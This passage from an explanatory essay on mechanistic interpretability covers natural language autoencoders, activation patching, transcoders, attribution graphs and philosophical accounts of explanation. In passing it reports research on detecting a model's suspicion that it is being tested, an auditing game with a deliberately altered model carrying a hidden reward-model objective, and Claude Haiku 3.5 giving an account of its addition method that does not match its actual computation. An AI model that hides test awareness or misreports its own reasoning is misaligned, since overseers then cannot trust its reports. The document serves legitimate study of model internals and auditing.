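4. The program adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. It adjusts the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to smaller errors.

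This loop does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and in early versions they sometimes became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for hidden codes, they also tried paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Each change made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

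The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average vector:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The pair scored between 0.3 and 0.4 with the summaries alone, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after the full training. At 0.7, the typical distance between the reconstruction and the original vector is still $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 55 per cent, of what always guessing the average would give.

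One test used the start of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 continues with a line that ends in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the vector at the line break, before the second line begins, already mentions a rabbit. The team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into two vectors, and the team added the difference between them, scaled up, to the model's stream at the line break:

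$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}}}{\lVert \hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}} \rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole vector with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The team suggests that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may lose part of it.

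Adding a vector made from text about a mouse might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt (background instructions) indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The team didn't name a number in the edit, so the result is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the model's preference for even numbers was fragile and didn't reappear when the team ran the same prompt through Anthropic's public service.

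The descriptions also contain false details, which the team calls *confabulations*. The descriptions for the carrot poem referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the passage never mentioned. To measure this, the team had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

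A description may be true even if some of it didn't come from the vector. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer more from a hint than the vector holds. In the test with the altered Haiku model, agents with an NLA often found the connection to reward models, sometimes because descriptions named the fictional study that had taught the model about the errors. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the study, and those descriptions might have come partly from its own weights. This matters to someone asking what the vector held during that pass, though it hardly matters to an investigator who only wants to know what the model has learned.

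### Readable, used and true

A vector can contain information that the model never uses. Suppose the two-number stream from the worked pass had a third number that was 1 for Spanish text and 0 for all other text. If the neuron's reading vector and both unembedding vectors had a zero in the third position, anyone with the trace could tell which texts were Spanish, but changing the number would never affect the output.

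Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in Sonnet 4.5. They gave it passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, with one of four tasks. The J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four. The team then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
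| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a switch of language partway through | Detected | Detected |

The results were similar for all eight passages. The model needs information about a passage's language to continue it, but it doesn't use the representation that the lens reads. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the readings and fluent Spanish in the output could easily have assumed that the first caused the second.

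A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its own lines in about the right place, so it must keep some record of their length, yet the lens shows no numbers. When the model is asked how long a line is, numbers appear, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changes its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap doesn't affect where the model breaks its lines. The absence of a concept from the readings is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

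Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a translation has captured the important part of a vector. The J-space part accounts for at most a tenth of a vector's variance but for most of its effect on multi-step answers, so an NLA could recover 80 per cent of the variance and miss that part completely.

An accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that each sentence in the description is true. The reconstructor can ignore a false sentence and build its vector from the others. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. The difference was too noisy to identify the false claims in a single description.

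Claims about the prompt can be checked against the prompt, but there is no such direct check for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, which is one of the things Anthropic most wants to detect. To check such claims indirectly, the team rewrote eleven tests to look more realistic. In every case, the descriptions then mentioned a test less often or equally often, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track the model's suspicion across many transcripts, but any single description could still be a confabulation.

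## From a readable vector to a causal step

A *step* in a computation consists of a named intermediate quantity, an operation on it, and a test showing that changing the quantity changes what follows. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed a step. The quantity is the animal, the operation finds its number of legs, and the test is the swap. Swapping the "Spanish" reading had no effect when the model continued the Spanish passage, so the reading wasn't part of a step in that task.

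Each layer runs many operations in parallel. For example, one head may copy a name while another detects repeated text. A single operation can also take several layers, because its parts may depend on one another. A layer therefore doesn't correspond to one step of the computation, and its number shows only roughly when something happened.

### Patching and ablation

*Ablation* removes an activation or sets it to a neutral value, and *patching* replaces it with its value from another run. The rest of the forward pass then continues from the changed value. The two-number model from the worked pass is small enough to show both:

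| Start of the stream | Neuron's activation | Logits of A and B | More likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.5 | 4 and 0.5 | A |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | B |
| (1, 2) | changed to 0 | 1 and 2 | B |
| (0.2, 0.8) | changed to 1.5 | 3.2 and −0.7 | A |

Setting the activation to 0 for the input (1, 2) makes B more likely, so the neuron was necessary for A to be the more likely output. Setting it to 1.5 for the other input makes A more likely, so the activation is also enough to produce A there.

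The result of an ablation can depend on which neutral value replaces the activation. Suppose the neuron's average activation over many texts is 0.75. If a researcher uses this average for the input (1, 2), the logits are 2.5 and 1.25, so A still has the higher logit. Zeroing the neuron tests whether the output depends on its contribution at all, whereas using the average tests whether the output depends on the particular value from this input. LLaMA2-7B failed completely when its massive activations were set to zero but worked normally when they were set to their averages.

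Lincroft and colleagues used patching on a large model that predicts "Rome" when the prompt asks which city the Colosseum is in. They took the layer-20 vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and inserted it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, and the prediction changed to "Paris". The logit lens ranked "France" first in that vector and "Paris" third. The patch shows that the vector contained enough information to change the predicted city. But because the patch replaced the whole vector, it doesn't show whether the later layers used information about the tower, the country or the city.

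A single trace can't provide this kind of evidence, because it records only what happened. The toy neuron's activation for (1, 2) is 1.5. A neuron with a reading vector of (0, 0) and a constant of 1.5 has that activation for every input. If the two neurons share a writing vector, their models have identical traces for (1, 2). But for (0.2, 0.8), the original model ranks B above A, and the other model does the opposite. Someone who also has the weights can work out what would have happened, but only by computing another forward pass.

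### Replacing the MLPs

Patching can test a quantity a researcher already suspects, but a forward pass has far too many activations, and combinations of them, to test them all. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find candidate steps on a single prompt before testing them.

The main obstacle is the MLPs. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a sum of many inputs, so the effect of any one input depends on all the others. A *transcoder* avoids some of this difficulty by replacing the MLP. It is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, describes only the vector it is given, not what the MLP does with that vector.

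Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

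JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training reduces the error in $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and penalises active features.

Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but it can hide something the model does. For example, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer version does not show.

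Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, whose predictions often differ from the original's. To study a particular prompt, the team therefore adds back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also copy the attention fractions and normalisation divisors from the original trace and hold them fixed, as RelP does. The result, called the *local replacement model*, reproduces every logit exactly. The corrections would guarantee this match even with a bad transcoder, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

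### Calculating the influences

With attention and normalisation fixed, the value of each feature before its threshold is a sum of separate contributions from earlier features. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t \cdot \left(J_{\ell}\, d_{s,\ell}\right)$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's reading vector. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries a vector from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position and layer, adding up every route along the stream and through the attention heads. The influence is the source's activation multiplied by how well the vectors it writes, once carried to the target, match the target's reading vector. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for models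 that also process images, but with a separate transcoder for each layer, so the sum has only one term.

Unlike the matrix in the J-lens, $J_{\ell}$ is specific to one prompt and leaves out paths through the MLPs, because other features already represent what the MLPs do.

Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 and writes the vector (1, 0.5). The only route from the source to the target is one head at the target's position, which gives the source's position 0.6 of its attention and copies vectors unchanged. The target's reading vector is (2, −1), and its dot product with (1, 0.5) is 1.5. The source's influence on the target is therefore 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8. If other sources contribute 0.7 and −0.4, the target's total is 2.1, which is above its threshold of 1, so the target is active. Without the first source, the total would be 0.3 and the target would be inactive. This prediction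 assumes that removing the source leaves the attention at 0.6.

An *attribution graph* shows these influences as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the correction terms and the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the team removes the ones that matter least. To estimate a feature's importance, they ignore the signs of the influences, scale them so that those entering each target add up to 1, and collect these shares in a matrix $A$. Adding up the paths of every length gives

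$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If an output receives 3 from one feature and −1 from another, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. A third feature that provides half of the first one's input has an indirect share of 0.375. By default, the program keeps the features responsible for about 80 per cent of the total influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of 500.

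Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. On a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The model was completing the acronym "NDAG", so only the word's first letter mattered, and the researchers treated the three features as one unit. Such groups make a graph readable, but they reflect the researchers' judgement and are not part of the model.

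### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The model could have found the state first and then its capital, or learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

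The graph has a path for the two-step method. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. Together, the "Texas" and "name a capital" features activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests that the model uses that association as well.

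To test the two-step path, the team suppressed each group of features and observed what happened:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin", but barely affected "name a capital". The model predicted the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "name a capital" and "say Austin", but barely affected "Texas".
- Suppressing "name a capital" led the model to predict words that were not capitals.

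The most informative test was a swap. The team traced the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found the corresponding features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the direct association, it would still have answered "Austin", because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

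This fits the definition of a step. The quantity is the state, the operation finds its capital, and changing the state produces the new state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels or groups to fit the results.

The experiments are less informative about how much each path contributed. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change a prediction, so they used negative multiples of the features' original values. Changing an activation from 2 to −2 has twice the direct effect of removing it. Some swaps also required unusually strong activations, especially when the new place was not a US state. Interventions this strong can show that a path works without showing how much the model relied on it in the original run.

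Some of the internal effects also follow almost automatically from the method. When the team changes a feature and holds attention fixed, the features it directly influences have to respond roughly as the formula predicts. The effects on later features and the output are the real test, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to the model's answers.

### Adding 36 and 59

People usually learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1, and then adding the tens. Haiku 3.5 works on different parts of the answer in parallel:

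1. One set of paths estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two numbers of about those sizes, which activates features for a sum near 92.
2. Another path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding those two digits, which activates features for a sum ending in 5.
3. Later features combine the results. Among numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

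The features in the middle of these paths work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate feature of some kind. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers $x$ and $y$ directly has a value of the form $h(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + c$. It follows that

$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its input would have to be above the threshold for both. If the feature reads the two numbers directly, each number contributes to the input separately, so the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one of them would then be above the threshold too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A single feature therefore can't detect a sum of exactly 5 by reading the two numbers directly.

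The team suppressed parts of the graph by reversing the sign of the features' activations. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers weakened the estimate but did not affect the last digit. These results are good evidence that the two calculations are largely separate. The exact wrong answers are harder to explain. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, and the model answered 91.

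The model also uses the last-digit table outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering starts from 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the wrong answers above, because changing one entry in the table changed the year's final digit to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9.

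Labelling the features was difficult even for addition. Ameisen and colleagues looked at examples of ordinary text and at first thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5. They corrected its label to 6 + 9 after running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can test a feature for refusing harmful requests on every possible input, so similar mistakes in labelling it are harder to find.

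It is also less certain that the table entries are the model's own units. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a 2025 review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, discusses separate evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so a transcoder could break a smooth helix into many separate entries. According to the review, an attribution graph is an "execution trace" of one problem and doesn't directly describe how the model adds numbers in general.

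### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku 3.5 how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers computed a graph for its answer of 95 in that conversation and found the same features as in the shorter prompt, including those for the sum's approximate size.

The reply describes the method taught in schools, and only the part about the last digit resembles what the team found. The team's explanation is that the model learned to add because correct sums helped it predict text, but learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations that people write. The reply also comes from later forward passes, and nothing in training requires those passes to describe the earlier one accurately.

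The graph covers only part of the computation, so it could have missed a carrying step. But even if the model also carries the 1, its reply leaves out the size estimate that the experiments show it uses. A model's plausible account of its method is therefore weak evidence of how it got the answer, even when the answer is right.

### What the graphs miss

The Dallas and addition prompts are among the method's successes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it revealed only a small part of the mechanism.

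Some of the failures come from the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues trained them for Haiku 3.5 and for a small research model with 18 layers. These are the figures for the largest of each:

| | 18-layer model | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Error in the reconstructed MLP outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Without the correction terms, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original only 50 per cent of the time. The test was harder than average because it left out tokens that the original predicted with at least 80 per cent confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a figure of 59 per cent for GPT-2 small.

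In an attribution graph, the errors appear as nodes that influence other features but have no inputs, so any path that leads back to one stops there. In the graph for a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all of the nodes at the scrambled words were errors. The graph contained features for refusing the request, but the team couldn't trace what had activated them. Unusual prompts like this one are often the ones people most want explained, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

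A transcoder can also predict the MLPs' outputs accurately but compute them differently. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the activations of the 18-layer model and its local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time, compared the effects on other features with the influences in the graphs, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore useful guides to which features affect which, but less reliable for long chains of steps.

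A standard graph leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. In Haiku 3.5, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and recognising a famous name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. The model answers partly because these features are off. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

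#### Unexplained attention

Holding the attention fractions fixed makes the influences easy to calculate, but it leaves out why each head attended where it did. In one of the team's examples, a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally, and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku 3.5 predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier and that a head copied it, but not how the head found that word among all the others.

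Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to answer such questions. Before the softmax, an attention score depends on the dot product of a query and a key, and each of these is a sum of contributions from features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

$$q_t \cdot k_s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

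The features with strengths $a_i$ are at the position that attends, and those with strengths $b_j$ are at the position it attends to. In the example, some heads first copy information about "Aunt" to the position of the next word, "Sally". Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to names, particularly names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the feature for such names from the keys in the important heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

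With 200 active features at each of two positions, there are 40,000 pairs to consider for every head. The sum also explains only one score at a time, while the attention fraction depends on how that score compares with the scores for all the other positions. In February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that tools for explaining attention to a particular token were still lacking. However, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, now supports graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which learned features replace the attention heads as well as the MLPs, including one for the Dallas prompt.

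### More than one chain of steps

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model followed several paths on almost every prompt, though an explanation such as "Dallas, therefore Texas, therefore Austin" suggests a single chain. For instance, when Haiku 3.5 completed a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, a path from his name to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general both made "basketball" more likely.

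A graph can show paths that are active together, but a model may also be capable of computing the same fact in ways that it doesn't normally use. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for such alternatives in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. On the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model has to process the name until its vector contains enough information to produce "German". They tested which layers were necessary for this:

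1. They found the earliest layer after which the name needed no further processing. To do this, they copied the name's vector from that layer into all later ones and checked that the model still answered "German".
2. They looked for layers to skip before that point. The name's vector went straight from one chosen layer to the next, while the skipped layers received vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English".
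3. They skipped as many layers as possible at each stage without changing the answer.

On average, the processing finished by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Nearly all facts needed several layers, but the path skipped at least one layer for 33 per cent of the facts in Llama and 79 per cent in Qwen.

When Hochman and colleagues allowed the path to end later, they found a different path for 80 per cent of the facts in Llama and 83 per cent in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. In about a third of cases, they could also make a working path by joining the beginning of one to the end of the other. Their search did not try every combination of layers, so there may be many more working paths.

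The final vector also did not always contain everything the model needed. For 44.5 per cent of the facts in Llama, the model answered wrongly when only this vector was supplied to the later layers and Bill Gates was used in the earlier ones. In those cases, information from earlier versions of the name's vector had probably also reached later words in the prompt. A fact can therefore depend on several layers and positions, with no single activation where the model retrieves it.

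The experiments show what the layers can do when researchers rearrange them. In an ordinary run, the vector from layer 4 never goes directly to layer 12, and Hochman and colleagues can't tell whether the model uses the later paths when nobody intervenes. Those paths could be leftovers from training. The evidence for redundancy is therefore stronger for what a model can compute than for what it computes on a normal prompt.

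Redundancy also complicates ablation, because other components may start to compensate for the ablated one. Hochman and colleagues cite two earlier findings. In GPT-2 small, "backup heads" take over a task only when the usual heads are disrupted. Models also tend more generally to repair their own output after an ablation, which is called the *hydra effect*.

Suppose a main component adds 3 to a token's logit. A backup in a later layer reads this contribution $m$ and adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - m)$. In the normal run, the backup adds nothing, because 2 − 3 is negative. If a researcher ablates the main component, $m$ becomes 0 and the backup adds 2. The logit therefore falls by only 1, although the main component had contributed 3. The backup's activation was zero in the original trace, so a researcher reading only that trace would have had no reason to think the backup mattered.

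Kamath and colleagues may have seen this effect in the Aunt Sally example. To stop the model from predicting "Sally", they had to intervene on between 3 and 10 per cent of its heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that heads in later layers had been compensating for the disrupted ones, but they have not yet studied this in detail.

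## Whether knowing the formula answers why

Patching, transcoders and attribution graphs all add something to the trace, either experiments or new descriptions of its vectors. One might object that nothing needs adding, because the trace and the weights already explain every number:

1. Every value in the trace follows from the weights and earlier values.
2. Deriving a fact from laws and starting conditions explains it.
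3. The trace and the weights therefore explain every value.

The values follow in this way, apart from rounding that depends on the order of additions. The dispute is over whether deriving a fact is enough to explain it.

### Explaining by deriving

The idea comes from the philosophy of science. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deductive argument. Its premises must be true, the fact being explained must follow from them, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deriving the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. Hempel thought such an argument provides understanding because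 it shows that the fact was to be expected.

The two-number pass fits this pattern. The premises are the starting stream (1, 2) and the model's formulas, which together imply that A's logit must be 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.

It is less clear that the premises include a law. Hempel contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure", which is a law, with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which could be true only by coincidence. The neuron's formula resembles the gas law because it holds for every possible input, including those nobody has tried, but it applies to only one neuron in one model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether such narrow generalisations are laws, and biology and economics rely on many of them. Rejecting the trace as an explanation on this ground would also mean rejecting many explanations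 in those sciences, so it is reasonable to count the formulas as laws.

The argument doesn't cover the choice of token. If a random draw continues the milk sentence with "John", which had a probability of 4.54 per cent, that result doesn't follow from the forward pass. Hempel allowed for statistical explanations, but only of likely outcomes. Wesley Salmon, a later philosopher of science, argued that we understand the unlikely outcomes of a chance process just as well as the likely ones, once we know everything that affected the odds. One could also say that the forward pass explains the probability but not the draw. Someone who had also recorded the random-number generator's state could usually derive the draw.

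### The straightforward explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term *straightforward explanation* for a trace offered as the explanation of an output. They note that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. Every network has such an explanation for every input, but they consider it usually poor because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They want compact explanations in terms of the features the network has learned.

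In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they assess the straightforward explanation against qualities that philosophers have proposed as signs of a good explanation. These are the main verdicts:

| Quality | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|
| Accurate and precise | Yes, it represents the computation completely |
| Causal, step by step | Yes |
| Testable | Yes |
| Simple | No, it doesn't compress the weights at all |
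| Fruitful | No, it makes no new predictions |
| Unifying | No, it treats every input separately |
| Hard to vary | No, a small change to one weight rarely affects performance |
| Based on general laws | No, it contains no principles about networks in general |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the trace as a valid mechanistic explanation but call it a bad one, because they most value explanations that are simple, fruitful and hard to vary.

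Some of these verdicts depend on what needs explaining. The trace is very hard to vary as an explanation of why A's logit is exactly 4, since changing the activation from 1.5 to 1.6 breaks the derivation. But many of its digits could be different if it only has to explain why A's logit is higher than B's.

The verdict on unification is also less damaging than it looks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how well an explanation $E$ connects several observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by

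$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

If an explanation predicts every output with certainty, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 1, so the logarithm is zero. The traces of many runs together score zero, but so would a one-line rule that predicted the same outputs perfectly, so the main objection to the traces has to be their length.

The length of an explanation matters to Ayonrinde and Jaburi because they link understanding to compression. An equation and a starting position can replace a list of a pendulum's positions at a thousand moments, and they also predict where the pendulum will be next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that being short isn't enough. A zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand, so an explanation also has to be in a form that a person can use.

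### Derivations that explain nothing

Philosophers have well-known counterexamples to the idea that a derivation is always an explanation. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long. The pole's height, the sun's angle and the laws of light explain the shadow's length. We can use the same laws to calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. That derivation is just as valid, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

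One can reverse a neural network's formulas in the same way. In the two-number model, A's logit is 1 + 2a, where a is the activation, so a logit of 4 implies an activation of 1.5. The logit doesn't explain the activation, because the model computed the activation first. One can even derive A's logit from B's, although neither affects the other. B's logit is 2 − a, so a logit of 0.5 for B implies an activation of 1.5 and therefore a logit of 4 for A.

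Other counterexamples contain irrelevant facts. In one of Salmon's, a man named John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so Jones won't. The argument is sound, but the pills aren't the reason he won't get pregnant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Salmon's conclusion that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

A trace contains many irrelevant facts. For the milk sentence, the 804,112 logits at the sixteen positions before the last make up more than a fifth of the trace but have no effect on the next token.

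A common view is that these derivations fail to explain because an explanation has to cite causes. The shadow doesn't cause the pole's height, and the pills don't cause Jones's failure to get pregnant. A defender of the trace can accept this and require the derivation to follow the order of the computation and omit any value the result doesn't depend on. The model's formulas determine both the order and the dependencies. The counterexamples therefore refute the claim that every derivation explains, but not the narrower claim that a trace trimmed in this way does.

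### When the details miss the point

Hilary Putnam's essay *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) also uses an example to challenge the narrower claim. A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole 1 inch wide. A rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, fits through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could derive that the peg does not pass through the round hole by calculating the motion of every particle in the peg and the board. This derivation would cite real causes in the right order, but Putnam thought it was either a terrible explanation or no explanation at all.

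A much better explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is wider than the round hole. This explanation applies to wooden and steel pegs at any rotation. The particle calculation covers only one attempt with one peg.

A trace of GPT-2 small also contains unnecessary detail. Rotating the model's residual stream changes the stream's coordinates without changing any output. An explanation of why the model outputs "Mary" that mentions these coordinates therefore includes details that could have been different without affecting the output.

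Hofstadter, in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), imagines a computer made of dominoes that stand up again after falling. A user enters a number by lining up that many dominoes, and loops of dominoes test whether the number is divisible by 2, by 3, and so on. If a test finds a divisor, a particular row falls. The user enters 641, and an observer asks why a certain domino in that row never falls.

One answer is that the domino before it never falls, which is true but only raises the same question about that domino. The other answer is that 641 is prime. Hofstadter considers this the best explanation and perhaps the only one. He argues that someone who understands how the dominoes are arranged can explain the result without following each one. He doesn't claim that primality exerts an extra force, since the dominoes obey the ordinary laws of physics throughout.

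The better answer, "because 641 is prime", depends on the dominoes being arranged correctly. Suppose the builder mistakenly made the network test only for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The row still doesn't fall for 641, but it also doesn't fall for 121, which is 11 × 11. In both cases the correct explanation is that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. "Because 641 is prime" is no longer correct, even though 641 is prime and the network gave the right answer. You could see this from a record of the falling dominoes, because it would contain no test for divisibility by 11.

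Explanations of language models face the same risk. Saying that Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin" because Austin is the capital of Texas is like saying that the domino stood because 641 is prime. The explanation is useful if the model's computation uses that fact, and Lindsey and colleagues needed internal experiments to show that it does. Haiku's high-level explanation of how it adds was also plausible, but it didn't match the method they found.

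### What else an explanation might need

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question has an implied contrast. The answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on whether the question is why it was Adam rather than someone else, why he chose an apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away.

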